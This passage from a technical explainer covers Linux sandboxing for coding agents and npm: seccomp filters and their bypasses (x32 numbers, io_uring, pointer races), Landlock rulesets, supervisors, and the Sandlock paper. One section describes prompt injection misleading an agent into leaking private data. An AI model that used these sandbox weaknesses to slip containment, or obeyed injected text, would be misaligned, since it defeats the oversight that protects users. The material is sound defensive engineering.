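  /*  2 */ LOAD(nr),
  /*  3 */ IF_GE(0x40000000, 6, 0),        /* x32 call: go to 10 */
  /*  4 */ IF_EQ(__NR_socket, 0, 3),       /* not socket(): go to 8 */
  /*  5 */ LOAD(args[0]),                  /* the kind of network */
  /*  6 */ IF_EQ(AF_INET, 2, 0),           /* IPv4: go to 9 */
  /*  7 */ IF_EQ(AF_INET6, 1, 0),          /* IPv6: go to 9 */
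  /*  8 */ RETURN(SECCOMP_RET_ALLOW),
  /*  9 */ RETURN(SECCOMP_RET_ERRNO | EACCES),
  /* 10 */ RETURN(SECCOMP_RET_KILL_PROCESS),
};
```

When a test calls `socket(AF_INET, ...)`, the kernel runs instructions 0 to 6 and jumps to 9, and the test receives "Permission denied". When a test reads a file, the kernel jumps from instruction 4 to 8 and carries out the call.

Instruction 5 loads only the lower 32 bits of the argument, although the record holds 64, because the kernel ignores the upper half for arguments of this type. A filter that compared all 64 bits would check a different value from the one the kernel uses.

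For Ana's tests, this filter is a poor substitute for the empty network namespace because it blocks the internet sockets that tests need to contact their own servers over the loopback device. It also doesn't affect sockets that the launcher had already opened and passed on. It still allows local Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data.

### The pointer limit and check-then-use races

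The example works because the kind of network is passed directly as a number. For text and other larger data, the argument is a pointer, the address in the program's memory where the data begins. When a program calls `open("/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519", O_RDONLY)`, the first argument in `seccomp_data` is an address such as 0x7ffd3c10. A BPF filter has no instruction for reading the memory at that address, so it can't tell whether the program is opening the SSH key or `package.json`.

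The second argument of `open` is a plain number that specifies how the program will use the file. Kerrisk (2023), in *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface*, demonstrates a filter that checks this number. It lets a program open an existing file for reading, returns an error if the program tries to open one for writing, and kills the program if it tries to create one. But the filter applies the same rule to every file, so it couldn't let the tests write only in the project folder.

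A filter also can't check network addresses, because `connect` receives a pointer to the address. It therefore can't allow the package registry and refuse the rest of the internet, so `npm install` needs either unrestricted sockets or another mechanism to restrict them.

Kernel developers chose this limit to avoid time-of-check-to-time-of-use (TOCTOU) races, in which data changes after it is checked but before it is used. If filters could follow pointers, a program could call `open` with a pointer to a harmless path, which the filter would read and approve. Before the kernel read the path again to find the file, another thread in the program could overwrite it with the path of the SSH key. The kernel would then open the key without the filter having approved it.

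A program can't change the numbers in `seccomp_data` during the check, because the kernel has already copied them. Path rules need a check deeper in the kernel, after it has worked out which file the path refers to. Landlock, a later Linux feature, makes its checks at that point.

### Why the kernel documentation says it "isn't a sandbox"

The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." It describes seccomp as a tool for sandbox developers and warns that elaborate filters could be mistaken for a complete solution. Rules about what a program may do with particular data should come from other mechanisms, such as a kernel security module.

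To steal SSH keys, the supplyhub package's install script had to open a file, read it, create a socket and send data. An ordinary `npm install` makes the same calls, so a filter that allows npm to work would also allow the theft. The two differ in the file path and the network address, which the filter can't read. In Ana's sandbox, the mount namespace makes the key inaccessible and the network namespace stops the script from sending data out. A filter would protect the kernel, which enforces both namespaces.

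### The same number can mean different calls

A filter has to check the architecture first because system call numbers depend on it. A 64-bit Intel or AMD processor can run 32-bit programs, in which call 41 is `dup`, which copies a file descriptor. A filter that blocked sockets by testing only for 41 would block `dup` in these programs and let them create sockets. The filter has to repeat the architecture check on every call, since a 64-bit process can use `execve` to start a 32-bit program.

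Linux on these processors has a third numbering, x32, for programs that use 64-bit instructions but 32-bit addresses. It's easy to miss because the kernel reports the same architecture value for x32 calls as for normal 64-bit calls. Only the call number differs, because x32 adds 0x40000000 to it. A filter that refuses a list of calls by number and ignores x32 would let a program make the same calls under their x32 numbers. Instruction 3 in the example prevents this by killing any process that uses an x32 number.

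The example would also kill every program on an ARM laptop, since the architecture never matches. Developers can avoid writing such checks by hand with libseccomp, a library that lets them write rules using system call names and generates the BPF program.

### Allow lists and deny lists

The example is a deny list, which blocks the calls it names and allows all others. The manual strongly recommends an allow list, which permits only the calls it names, because a deny list becomes outdated whenever Linux gains a dangerous new call. A deny list can also miss existing calls, since there is often more than one way to do the same thing. Kerrisk's teaching example blocks `open` and its newer version `openat`, but his notes add that two other calls for opening files still get through.

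Allow lists fail by breaking harmless programs instead. When a program calls `fork()`, it runs a C library function, which may use a system call other than `fork`. Kerrisk demonstrates this with a filter that returns one error for `fork` and a different one for `clone`. When his program calls the library's `fork` function, it receives the error for `clone`. A library update can also change which system call a function uses. Version 2.26 of glibc, the most common C library on Linux, switched its `open` function from the `open` system call to `openat`, so an allow list that included `open` but not `openat` would have stopped working.

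These failures may not appear until the program runs rarely used code. Kerrisk advises treating a filter like any other production software and testing it on every platform where it will run. That is reasonable for a browser, whose developers know what the program does, but Ana doesn't know which calls her project's tests will need next month, especially if an agent is writing them. She can still use an allow list for a single argument. If her filter permitted `socket` only for local Unix sockets, it would also refuse Bluetooth, raw network packets and any kind of network that Linux adds later.

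### io_uring: operations that don't pass the filter

Seccomp filters system calls by their number and arguments, but a program can use io_uring, a Linux interface for fast input and output, to request operations without making a separate system call for each one. The program first calls `io_uring_setup`, which creates queues in memory shared with the kernel, and then writes requests into a queue, for example to open a file or create a socket. One system call can submit a whole batch. The kernel runs the seccomp filter on that call but not on the queued requests, so the example filter would not refuse an internet socket requested this way.

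Until recently, the only remedy was to block io_uring completely. In *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions*, Axboe (2026), who maintains io_uring, acknowledges the common complaint that it doesn't work with seccomp and notes that this leaves tools such as Docker little choice but to disable it. He submitted a separate set of filters for io_uring in February 2026, and Linus Torvalds merged them on 10 February for Linux 7.0 (*History log of /linux/io_uring/bpf_filter.h*).

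The new filters are also BPF programs, but the kernel runs them on each queued request. Axboe (2026), in *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support*, explains that they run after the kernel has copied the request's data into its own memory. The filters can therefore examine some data that the program passed by pointer without risking a race. The first version can check what kind of socket a program requests and some of the options for opening a file. Child processes inherit the filters, and later filters can only add restrictions. A filter can allow or refuse a request but can't fake its result, which rules out the trick that makes seccomp filters dangerous to setuid programs.

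This change does not affect existing seccomp filters, because the launcher has to install the io_uring filters separately. Ana's simplest option is still to add one comparison to her filter to refuse `io_uring_setup`. Programs that use io_uring only as an optional speedup will then fall back to ordinary system calls, which the filter checks.

### Docker's default profile

Docker applies a seccomp filter to every container unless the user turns it off or supplies another. The user writes a custom filter as a JSON file, called a profile, that sets a default action and lists system calls by name.

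The default profile is an allow list that permits most system calls. Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues (2020), in *Confine*, counted 326 system calls in the Linux version they used, of which the profile blocked 49 completely and four only for certain arguments. The blocked calls include those for mounting file systems, loading kernel modules and restarting the machine. Few programs in a container need them, and an attacker could do a lot of damage with them. By the same paper's analysis, the profile blocked 25 known kernel vulnerabilities.

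The other 270 or so calls remain available because one profile has to suit databases, web servers and compilers. The profile still interferes with some programs, such as bubblewrap, which needs to create namespaces and mount folders. A coding agent inside a Docker container usually can't start it unless someone loosens the profile.

### What filtering costs

The kernel runs the filters on every system call, including the permitted ones, so filtering slows every call. Kerrisk measured the worst case on Linux 5.2 by repeating `getppid`, a call that does almost nothing except return the ID of the parent process. With a filter that ran six instructions per call, the loop took 20% longer when the kernel translated the filter into machine code and 75% longer when it interpreted each instruction. Even a filter with a single instruction added 10%, so a good part of the slowdown comes from starting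 the filter.

Rossi and colleagues ran a similar call, `getpid`, a million times on Linux 6.8. It took 166 nanoseconds on average without a filter and 217 with one. They also measured nine servers under load and compared the response time that 90% of requests stayed within. Results for five of them show the range:

| Server | Without filter (ms) | With seccomp (ms) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nginx | 7.407 | 7.414 | 0.1% |
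| PostgreSQL | 5.034 | 5.101 | 1.3% |
| Bind | 312.776 | 326.209 | 4.3% |
| MySQL | 27.165 | 28.673 | 5.6% |
| Lighttpd | 11.442 | 12.578 | 9.9% |

Nginx and Lighttpd are both web servers, yet they are at opposite ends of the table, and the paper doesn't explain why. In *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025), some benchmarks ran faster with filters than without, which means random variation was larger than the effect. A developer running tests on a laptop is unlikely to notice the slowdown. Filtering time increases with the number of instructions the filter executes, so it helps to put the rules for the most frequent calls first.

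### Generating filters automatically

Because writing an allow list by hand is difficult, several research groups have tried to generate one from the program itself. The simplest way is to run the program, record its system calls and allow only those. This misses calls the program makes only in rare situations. For example, the web server Nginx uses the call `unlink` to delete old cached files only when its cache is full. If the cache never fills up during the recording but does so weeks later, the filter blocks `unlink` and the server fails.

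Confine, built by Ghavamnia and colleagues, examines the program's code instead. It first runs a Docker container for 30 seconds, but only to see which programs start. It then works out which library functions these programs could call and which system calls those functions could make, and blocks all others. For Nginx, it lists 160 necessary calls, while an earlier study that recorded a running server found 76. Some of the extra calls are ones Nginx would never make in practice, but Confine includes them to avoid missing any that it needs.

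In tests on 150 popular container images, Confine disabled at least 145 of the 326 system calls for about half of the images. The number ranged from 100 to 219, and was 150 for the image of Node.js, which npm runs on. All but four of the containers ran properly under their new filters, although only ten of the images were tested with realistic workloads.

The paper also reports that the filters block 51 known kernel vulnerabilities beyond the 25 that Docker's profile already blocks. That total includes any vulnerability that at least one of the 150 filters blocks. Twenty-six of the 51 involve `ioctl`, a call for controlling devices, and only one image could do without it. Seven of the vulnerabilities were blocked in more than 130 images, which is a better guide to what a typical user would gain.

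Confine produces a deny list drawn from the system calls that existed when it ran. If a later kernel adds a call, the filter allows it until someone generates a new filter.

According to Rossi and colleagues, the tool sysfilter finds every system call a compiled program could reach, but its lists are too long for programs that load libraries while running. *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (2020) presents Chestnut, which analyses the code, then refines the list by running the program.

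A server often needs more system calls while starting than afterwards. Temporal specialization, another method by Ghavamnia's group, therefore gives a server one filter for starting up and a stricter one for answering requests. It requires the source code and a modified compiler. SPEAKER, an earlier tool based on the same idea, removed over 50% of the calls for containers that store data, according to the survey *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026).

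SysComb extends the idea to any number of phases without using seccomp or requiring changes to the program. An administrator loads monitoring programs into the kernel to detect when a server enters a new phase and switch its filter. Rossi and colleagues divided the work of nine servers into four phases and recorded the calls in each. When filters could only become stricter, as in seccomp, the servers had about 21% fewer calls available while answering requests than with a single filter. For 17 of 45 sampled kernel vulnerabilities, the stricter filters protected more of the servers than a single filter did.

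All nine servers passed their test suites under filters generated this way. But the researchers had used the same test suites to record the calls, so this doesn't show that the servers would work under the filters when they do something the tests don't cover.

These methods work better for a server that does the same work every day than for a coding agent. An analysis of Node.js covers the engine and its libraries, not the JavaScript that the engine runs, so every package gets the same list. The list also leaves out any compiler or other program that the tests start, unless Ana adds it by hand. Phases are no easier to apply, because SysComb can't follow JavaScript functions without information about the engine's internals.

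Even a perfect list would leave flaws exposed in the calls that every program needs. For example, the JavaScript engine can't run without the threading calls that the GhostLock exploit used. Rossi and colleagues' sample includes a vulnerability in `write`, and none of the nine servers' filters blocked it.

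## Landlock: file and network rules a process sets for itself

Landlock, added in Linux 5.13 in 2021, lets an ordinary process limit its own access to files, network ports and some other resources. The kernel applies the limits after it has worked out which file a path refers to, so a process can block its own access to an SSH key while still reading `package.json`. A seccomp filter can't distinguish between the two files. The process needs no administrator rights and keeps its normal view of the file system.

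Landlock's main developer, Mickaël Salaün, started it in 2016 as an extension of seccomp. In *Landlock*, a paper on its design, Salaün (2024) explains that the system call layer turned out to be the wrong place for rules about files and sockets. Landlock instead became a kernel security module like SELinux and AppArmor, but one that any process can use. It works alongside the other modules and can only add to their restrictions.

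### Three system calls

A launcher sets up a Landlock sandbox with three calls:

1. `landlock_create_ruleset` creates a ruleset and lists the kinds of action that it handles, such as reading files or making TCP connections. Once the ruleset is in force, the kernel refuses every handled action unless a rule allows it.
2. `landlock_add_rule` adds an exception, for example that programs may read and execute files under `/usr`. The launcher opens the folder first and passes its file descriptor to the kernel, not its path.
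3. `landlock_restrict_self` applies the ruleset to the calling thread and to every process it starts from then on.

As with seccomp, an ordinary process has to turn on no_new_privs before the third call, which protects setuid programs.

With one exception, the kernel restricts only the kinds of action that the ruleset lists. Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock*, the kernel's current documentation, that this is for compatibility. If a ruleset covered everything the kernel could restrict, a system update that added new kinds of restriction could break programs that worked before.

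### A ruleset for npm install

In pseudocode, Ana's launcher could restrict `npm install` like this:

```
rules = create_ruleset(handles: all file actions, TCP connections)

add_rule(rules, folder "/usr",           allow: read, execute)
add_rule(rules, folder "/etc",           allow: read)
add_rule(rules, folder "/home/ana/shop", allow: all file actions)
add_rule(rules, TCP port 443,            allow: connect)

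turn on no_new_privs
restrict_self(rules)
execve("npm install")
```

Port 443 is the standard port for HTTPS, which npm uses to reach the package registry. npm would also need a few devices, such as `/dev/null`, and a place for its cache and temporary files. Ana should put the cache and temporary files in the project folder. Bubblewrap gave the sandbox its own empty `/tmp`, but a Landlock rule for `/tmp` would give npm access to the real one, including any files other programs have left there.

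Suppose a package's install script tries to read `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`. The kernel follows the path to the file, then checks the file and each folder above it (`.ssh`, `ana`, `home` and the root folder) for a rule that allows reading. It finds none, so the script gets a "Permission denied" error. If the script tries to read `/home/ana/shop/package.json`, the kernel finds a rule on `shop` that allows reading and permits the request.

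Each rule belongs to an inode, the kernel's record of a file or folder, which stays the same when the name changes. A symbolic link from the project to the key doesn't help the script, because the kernel follows the link and checks the key's real location. The kernel also doesn't read the path again after the check, so there is no check-then-use race. It keeps the rules only in memory, so they leave no trace on the disk when the last restricted process exits.

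A hard link is harder to handle because it gives the same file a second location. Landlock refuses to link or move a file into a folder where the sandboxed process would have more access to it than before. Many programs copy a file when they get the error code for linking or moving between different file systems, so Landlock returns that code where a copy could succeed. The script can't read the key, so it still couldn't copy it.

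Landlock also prevents a sandboxed process from inspecting or controlling processes outside the sandbox, even without a rule for this. So the script can't search the memory of Ana's other programs for secrets.

### Stacked rulesets can only narrow access

A restricted process can apply another ruleset to itself, and the kernel adds it as a new layer. An action is allowed only if every layer allows it. If Ana's test runner adds a ruleset that allows reading in `shop` but writing only in `shop/results`, the tests can no longer change `package.json`, even though her launcher's ruleset permits it. A malicious package could add a layer that allows access to the whole disk, but it would gain nothing, because no call removes a layer and the first one still applies.

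Within one layer, rules can only add access. Ana can't allow the project folder and then exclude the `.env` file with the database passwords, because the kernel would find the rule on `shop` and allow the read. She could instead list the project's other files and folders one by one and update the list whenever a new one appeared, but moving the passwords out of the project is easier.

A process can have at most 16 Landlock layers, and trying to add another returns an error. A launcher therefore shouldn't use several layers for rules that would fit in one.

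### Versions of the interface

Landlock began with a small set of file rules, and its developers have extended it about twice a year. Each extension has a number, called the ABI version. The following table combines the list in Linux man-pages' *Landlock* (2026) with the newer kernel documentation.

| Version | Linux release | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Rules for reading, writing, executing, creating and deleting files |
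| 2 | 5.19 | Moving and linking files between folders, which version 1 always refuses |
| 3 | 6.2 | Control over truncating files, which can erase their contents |
| 4 | 6.7 | TCP ports, for connecting and for accepting connections |
| 5 | 6.10 | Control commands (`ioctl`) sent to devices |
| 6 | 6.12 | Limits on signals and on abstract Unix sockets, which have a name but no file path |
| 7 | 6.15 | Settings for logging refused requests |
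| 8 | 7.0 | Restricting all threads of a process at once |
| 9 | 7.1 | Unix sockets that have a file path |
| 10 | 7.2 | UDP ports, and a way to silence expected log entries |
| 11 | 7.3 | Turning on no_new_privs in the same step as the ruleset |
| 12 | Probably 7.4 | Rules for capabilities and for creating or joining namespaces |

The Linux release given for version 12 is an inference. The kernel documentation of October 2026 describes the new rules, but *Landlock update for v7.3-rc1* (Salaün, 2026) doesn't list them among the changes submitted for Linux 7.3.

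Before Landlock version 6, a sandboxed malicious package could kill any of Ana's other programs by sending them signals. Before version 9, it could use the D-Bus socket to run commands outside the sandbox, even if no rule allowed access to the socket's folder. Bubblewrap's namespaces prevent both on older kernels.

Version 12 addresses the dispute over user namespaces by letting a launcher either stop a program from creating them or allow them but make most capabilities unusable inside them. The documentation recommends restricting namespaces and capabilities together, because limiting only one leaves a way to reach more of the kernel's code.

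### Old kernels: enforce what is available or refuse to run

Before requesting restrictions, a program should check which Landlock ABI version the kernel supports by calling `landlock_create_ruleset` with a special flag. If it requests a restriction that the kernel doesn't support, the kernel rejects the whole ruleset. The program can't assume that the version it was written for is available, because Linux distributions offer several kernels with the same set of programs, and administrators can turn Landlock off at boot. The kernel's release number is also an unreliable guide, since some distributions add new features to older kernels.

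Salaün recommends a best-effort approach: the program drops any restrictions the kernel doesn't support and enforces the rest. In the sample code from Linux man-pages, a program that finds no Landlock support prints a message and continues unrestricted. This makes sense for developers who sandbox their own software. An image viewer is useful without a sandbox, and its users would rather have partial protection than a program that won't start.

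The argument is much weaker for untrusted code. On a kernel with Landlock version 3, a best-effort launcher would drop the TCP rule from Ana's ruleset, and packages could connect to any port. On a kernel without Landlock, they could also read the SSH key. In both cases `npm install` would succeed, so neither Ana nor the agent would have reason to suspect that any rules were missing.

A launcher for a coding agent should therefore refuse to run the command if the kernel can't enforce the rules that the policy depends on. It can still apply the other rules on a best-effort basis. Ana's ruleset needs at least version 4, or version 9 if the laptop runs D-Bus and Landlock is the only barrier. The launcher could also switch to bubblewrap when Landlock is too old. Users may respond to a refusal by turning the sandbox off, so the error message needs to explain what is missing.

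### Why ports are not hostnames

The rule for port 443 lets `npm install` connect to any machine on that port, which almost every website uses, and not just to the package registry. If a package collects Ana's environment variables and posts them to an attacker's HTTPS server, Landlock allows the connection.

Salaün argues that port numbers are useful because they identify well-known services, and that application developers mostly have no reason to restrict a program to one machine. The kernel also never receives the machine's name, because a program looks up the name first and then passes the kernel only a numerical address. This reasoning suits a mail program that has to contact many servers, but Ana's policy names one particular service, so she still needs a proxy.

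If a test starts its own server on the laptop and has to connect to it on port 3000, Ana must add a rule for that port, which also allows connections to port 3000 on every other machine. The empty network namespace from the bubblewrap sandbox suits `npm test` better.

### Operations, protocols and open files that escape the rules

Landlock can't yet restrict several file operations, including reading a file's properties (`stat`), changing its permissions (`chmod`) and changing its extended attributes. A malicious package that Landlock stops from reading Ana's SSH key can still find out whether the key exists and how large it is. It could also make the key readable by other accounts on the laptop, after which OpenSSH would ignore the key.

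Ana's ruleset doesn't handle UDP, which npm may need to look up the registry's address, so a package can also send UDP packets anywhere. From version 10 she can limit UDP to port 53, the usual port for these lookups, but still on any machine. The TCP and UDP rules don't cover other protocols, such as SCTP and Multipath TCP. Early versions of Landlock restricted some of them by accident, and the developers treated this as a bug because it broke programs. A seccomp filter can block these protocols, since the protocol is one of the plain numbers passed to `socket`.

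Files that were already open when the limits took effect remain usable, as in the bubblewrap sandbox. A command usually inherits an open terminal, which a program on older systems could use to feed keystrokes to Ana's shell. The documentation therefore advises closing the terminal or reopening it with fewer rights.

Before version 8, `landlock_restrict_self` restricted only the thread that called it, not other threads already running in the process. A launcher avoids this by applying the ruleset before it starts any other threads.

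A process with file rules can't mount anything, because rearranging the file tree could undermine the rules, so bubblewrap doesn't work inside such a sandbox. To combine the two, the launcher can start bubblewrap first and have a small program inside it apply the Landlock ruleset before running the tests.

Landlock itself has also had flaws. According to Salaün's documentation, a process could once widen its access by moving or linking files after someone had moved a folder out of a bind mount. The developers have fixed this. Seccomp is still the tool for limiting a program's access to flaws elsewhere in the kernel.

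### Adoption and overhead

By 2024, Ubuntu, Fedora, Arch Linux, ChromeOS and Windows Subsystem for Linux all included Landlock, according to Salaün. Docker and other container tools had added Landlock's three system calls to their seccomp allow lists. A process can therefore use Landlock inside a Docker container, where bubblewrap usually can't start. Landlock also doesn't need user namespaces, so Ubuntu's restriction on them doesn't affect it.

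Programs using Landlock at that time included the network monitor Suricata and the compression tool XZ Utils. The coding agent Codex and the sandboxing tool Sandlock have also used it. In 2024, an attacker who had become a maintainer of XZ Utils hid a backdoor in it and quietly disabled its Landlock support. Salaün takes this as a clear sign that Landlock hinders attackers. It does suggest that this attacker considered the sandbox worth removing, but it also shows that whoever controls a program's code can remove a sandbox the program applies to itself. A package can't do this to Ana's ruleset, because her launcher applies it from outside.

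Salaün argues that Landlock's overhead is small but gives no benchmarks. The kernel checks most file rights when a process opens a file, so later reads and writes add no overhead. Landlock merges its layers into a single structure, in which the rights for one file or folder take up at most 32 bytes, whereas stacked seccomp filters run one after another. The main overhead is probably the walk from the file up to the root folder, which takes longer for deeply nested files. An `npm install` opens thousands of such files, so it would be a good test. Salaün lists caching the results of these walks as a planned improvement.

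## Supervisors: deciding while the program runs

Neither Landlock nor a seccomp filter can limit Ana's `npm install` to the package registry's address, because Landlock checks only the port and a filter receives only a pointer to the address. Her policy might also need to change during a task, for example to cut off the network once the packages are installed and the tests begin. Such decisions require a supervisor outside the sandbox that can examine each call as it happens and read the program's memory. Linux 5.0 added seccomp user notification, which lets a filter suspend a call and leave the decision to this supervisor.

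The feature began as a way to give containers more power. In 2018, the Linux news site LWN reported that the feature's developer, Tycho Andersen, wanted containers to load kernel modules, create device files and mount file systems under tight control. A container might be allowed to create `/dev/null` but not a new disk device. Such rules vary from site to site and are hard to write as a BPF program. Brauner's *Supervising and emulating syscalls* describes an early use in which a privileged supervisor checks a requested device against a list and creates it for the container. A sandbox uses the same feature to restrict untrusted code, which is much harder to do safely.

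### From the suspended call to the answer

When a package that `npm install` has started tries to connect to a server, the call goes through these steps, according to Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)*:

1. Before starting npm, the launcher's child process installs a filter with a special flag. The kernel returns a file descriptor, the listener, which the child passes to the supervisor.
2. The package calls `connect`. The filter returns the action USER_NOTIF, and the kernel puts the calling thread to sleep without carrying out the call.
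3. The supervisor reads a notification from the listener. It contains a unique ID, the number of the sleeping thread and the same `seccomp_data` record that the filter received.
4. The supervisor gathers any other information it needs. It can read the package's memory through the file `/proc/TID/mem`, where TID is the thread's number, and so find the address behind the pointer.
5. The supervisor sends an answer with the notification's ID, and the thread wakes up.

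The supervisor can choose among four answers:

| Answer | Effect on the program | Since Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The call fails with an error code that the supervisor chose | 5.0 |
| Result | The call appears to succeed and returns a value that the supervisor chose | 5.0 |
| Continue | The kernel carries out the original call | 5.5 |
| File descriptor | The program receives a file or socket that the supervisor opened | 5.9 |

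The original design had no "continue" option. *Deferring decisions to userspace?* (TheJH, 2018) pointed out that the supervisor could only imitate a call, not let it through.

If the supervisor crashes, the program doesn't gain access. In the manual's demonstration, calls that the filter would have sent to the dead supervisor fail with "Function not implemented". Ana's installation would lose its network connection halfway through. Speakers at the conference All Systems Go! (2025) chose this approach to run a file-sharing service in an unprivileged container and named the supervisor's resilience as the main constraint.

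According to the manual, each thread can also have only one listener, so a supervised program can't set up a second supervisor for its own children. In December 2025, Mikhalitsyn proposed a flag that would lift this limit by allowing nested listeners.

### Why "continue" is unsafe for data in memory

Suppose the supervisor reads the address from the package's memory, finds that it belongs to the package registry and answers "continue". The kernel then carries out the original call, which contains only a pointer to the address, so it reads the address from memory again. If another thread in the package has replaced the address in the meantime, the kernel connects to a server that the supervisor never approved. Seccomp filters avoid this check-then-use race by not following pointers.

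The manual therefore warns that supervisors "must not be used to make security policy decisions". Kinvolk's *bringing seccomp notify to runc and kubernetes* (2022), which introduces the feature for container software, also warns that a general-purpose policy agent of this kind isn't safe.

"Continue" is acceptable if another mechanism would stop the call if its arguments changed after the supervisor checked them. For example, if Ana's Landlock ruleset denies access to her SSH key, a supervisor can let `open` calls continue, because Landlock checks the file that the kernel actually opens. `connect` has no such second check when the policy depends on the address.

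### Making the connection for the program

The supervisor can avoid the race by making the connection itself. In pseudocode:

```
n       = receive(listener)              # connect(fd, pointer, length)
socket  = duplicate(n.thread, n.fd)
address = copy_memory(n.thread, n.pointer, n.length)

if not still_waiting(n.id):
    drop the request
else if address is on the allow list:
    result = connect(socket, address)
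    answer(n.id, result)
else:
    answer(n.id, error "Permission denied")
```

The system call `pidfd_getfd` performs the duplication in the second line. It gives the supervisor its own descriptor for the package's socket, so when the supervisor connects the socket, the package can use the connection. The supervisor checks a private copy of the address and connects with that same copy. Another thread can still overwrite the original, but the kernel never reads it again. For calls that create a descriptor, such as `open`, the supervisor can open the file and place the descriptor in the program, using the other feature that *The Seccomp Notifier* introduces.

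Andersen (2018) wrote in his patch message that a supervisor can avoid the race by reading all the memory it needs before applying its policy. The Linux kernel documentation still gives this advice. Copying the arguments first was enough in Andersen's version, where the supervisor had to handle every call itself, but not once "continue" existed, because the kernel might still use the originals.

The `still_waiting` check guards against two more problems. The package's thread may exit, and the kernel can then give its ID to an unrelated process. The supervisor would read that process's memory instead. A signal may also interrupt the call, letting the package continue and reuse the memory, so the supervisor would treat arbitrary bytes as an address. The manual says to repeat the check after every read, before using the data.

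Interruptions by signals were common in Go programs, according to LWN. The kernel now has an option to hold back non-fatal signals from when the supervisor receives a notification until it answers. The supervisor still has to avoid blocking, since a slow server could hold up its connection for seconds while other threads wait for answers.

### What Janus taught in 2003

*Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* notes that the idea of one process approving another's system calls is much older than seccomp. In *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003), Garfinkel described the mistakes that he and others had made over several versions of Janus, a sandbox in which a kernel module suspended sensitive calls and an ordinary process allowed or refused them. He already listed the addresses passed to `connect` and `bind` there among the arguments that a program could change after the check.

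Janus solved this problem with a kernel module that copied the arguments into kernel memory and made the kernel use that copy, so an approved call could safely continue. Linux's user notification makes no such copy. Garfinkel also suggested a proxy process that would access files for the program, and noted that this would remove the race. The supervisor that makes Ana's connections applies the same idea to the network.

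Several of Garfinkel's other lessons still apply to supervisors. Janus once kept its own record of which sockets used TCP and which used UDP. Its programmers had forgotten that `dup2` can make an existing descriptor number refer to a different socket, so a program could use UDP on a port where the policy allowed only TCP. Several people had looked over the code, but nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite several years later. Garfinkel advises asking the kernel for such facts instead of keeping a second record.

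File paths caused more trouble, because each process may have its own root folder and working directory. If the tests in Ana's bubblewrap sandbox open `/tmp/results`, for example, a supervisor outside the sandbox would find a different file at that path, or none. Symbolic links add further races, because a program can redirect a link after the supervisor checks it but before the file is accessed. Garfinkel shows that three attempts to prevent this by forbidding certain calls all fail.

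Janus didn't support multithreaded programs. One remedy considered was to forbid shared memory, which was reasonable when few Linux programs used threads. It would be useless for `npm test`, since the JavaScript engine depends on threads.

At the end of the paper, Garfinkel questioned whether system calls were the best place for these checks and pointed to the kernel security modules that Linux was about to introduce. Landlock is a kernel security module and avoids the path problems. A modern sandbox can therefore leave most file rules to Landlock and use a supervisor only for decisions that need one.

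### Sandlock's division of labour

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox for coding agents that divides the work this way. Wang is the founder and chief executive of Multikernel Technologies, which develops the tool. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute on a developer's own machine, so Wang and Zheng wanted a sandbox that starts quickly and needs no administrator rights, container images or namespaces.

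Their main design rule is to enforce each limit at the earliest point that can do so soundly:

| Layer | What it handles |
|---|---|
| Landlock | Access to files, TCP ports, signals and abstract Unix sockets |
| Seccomp filter | Calls to refuse outright, and calls to send to the supervisor |
| Supervisor | Network addresses, the arguments of new programs, captured file changes, and limits on memory and processes |

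If no layer can enforce a rule without a race, Sandlock refuses the operation. It also refuses to run on a kernel with a Landlock version below 6, which is the right choice for untrusted code. But Landlock can't block the D-Bus socket before version 9, and Sandlock's network rules specify TCP, UDP and ICMP destinations, so Ana should test whether her configuration stops packages from reaching that socket.

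Sandlock looks up each permitted hostname once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps the resulting addresses, so the owner of a permitted domain can't later point the name at another machine, such as a server on Ana's local network. But one address often serves many websites, so permission to contact the registry may also allow contact with other sites at the same address. Sandlock can apply finer rules by redirecting web traffic through a local proxy, but for encrypted traffic the program has to trust a certificate authority that the sandbox supplies. If the policy specifies only TCP ports, Landlock enforces it without the supervisor.

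The supervisor can't start a program for another process, because `execve` replaces the program of whichever process calls it. It has to answer "continue", despite the danger. Sandlock therefore uses the kernel's debugging interface to freeze every thread and process that shares the caller's memory before it reads the arguments and lets the call proceed. If the system doesn't permit the freezing, the call fails.

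The software that runs the agent can supply a function that examines these events and tightens the policy. In Wang and Zheng's example, `npm install` needs the network but a test run doesn't. When the function detects the start of the test runner, it can revoke network access without restarting the sandbox. This works for tightening the policy between phases but not for blocking particular tools, since a malicious package can rename a program or include its own version. The paper therefore treats arguments as a signal and relies on the other rules for containment.

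Sandlock's memory and process limits are weaker than those of control groups. The supervisor adds up the memory that programs request through certain system calls, so it misses some kinds of growth that don't use those calls. Wang and Zheng consider the limits adequate for faulty code but recommend control groups against deliberate attacks.

### Captured writes and separate stages

Sandlock can also hold back a command's file changes until the command finishes. The supervisor intercepts file operations and redirects writes to a separate folder. When the command reads a file it has changed, it gets the new version, and folder listings combine old and new files. When the command finishes, the developer can apply the changes, discard them or keep them aside for inspection. A second version of the feature uses a dedicated file system, BranchFS, so file operations don't each have to go through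 the supervisor.

This reduces the risk that Ana later runs a build script that the tests have altered, because she could review the changes before they reach the project. Reviewing is quick after a test run that should have changed nothing, but `npm install` can add thousands of files, and few people would read them all. Discarding the changes also doesn't take back anything the command has already sent over the network.

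Each stage of a pipeline, in which each program sends its output to the next, can have different permissions. In the paper's example, the first stage is allowed to read a folder of private data and runs `cat` on a file there. The second runs `tr`, which converts the text to capitals, and has no access to the folder. An attacker who took over `tr` could use only the text that arrived through the pipe.

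Wang and Zheng intend this mainly as a defence against prompt injection. An attack becomes dangerous when one process has private data, reads untrusted text and can send messages out. A developer could deny network access to the stage that reads a web page, and keep the page's text away from the stage that has network access. The kernel then enforces the separation even if injected text has misled the model. Sandlock doesn't check what passes through the pipe, though, so a hijacked stage can still send misleading text to the next one. The developer also has to divide the task into stages, which is difficult when a coding agent fixes bugs by reading files, running code and looking things up in one continuous session.

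### Measured speed and untested attacks

The paper compares Sandlock with an unprotected program and with Docker on a machine with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U and 8 GB of memory:

| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
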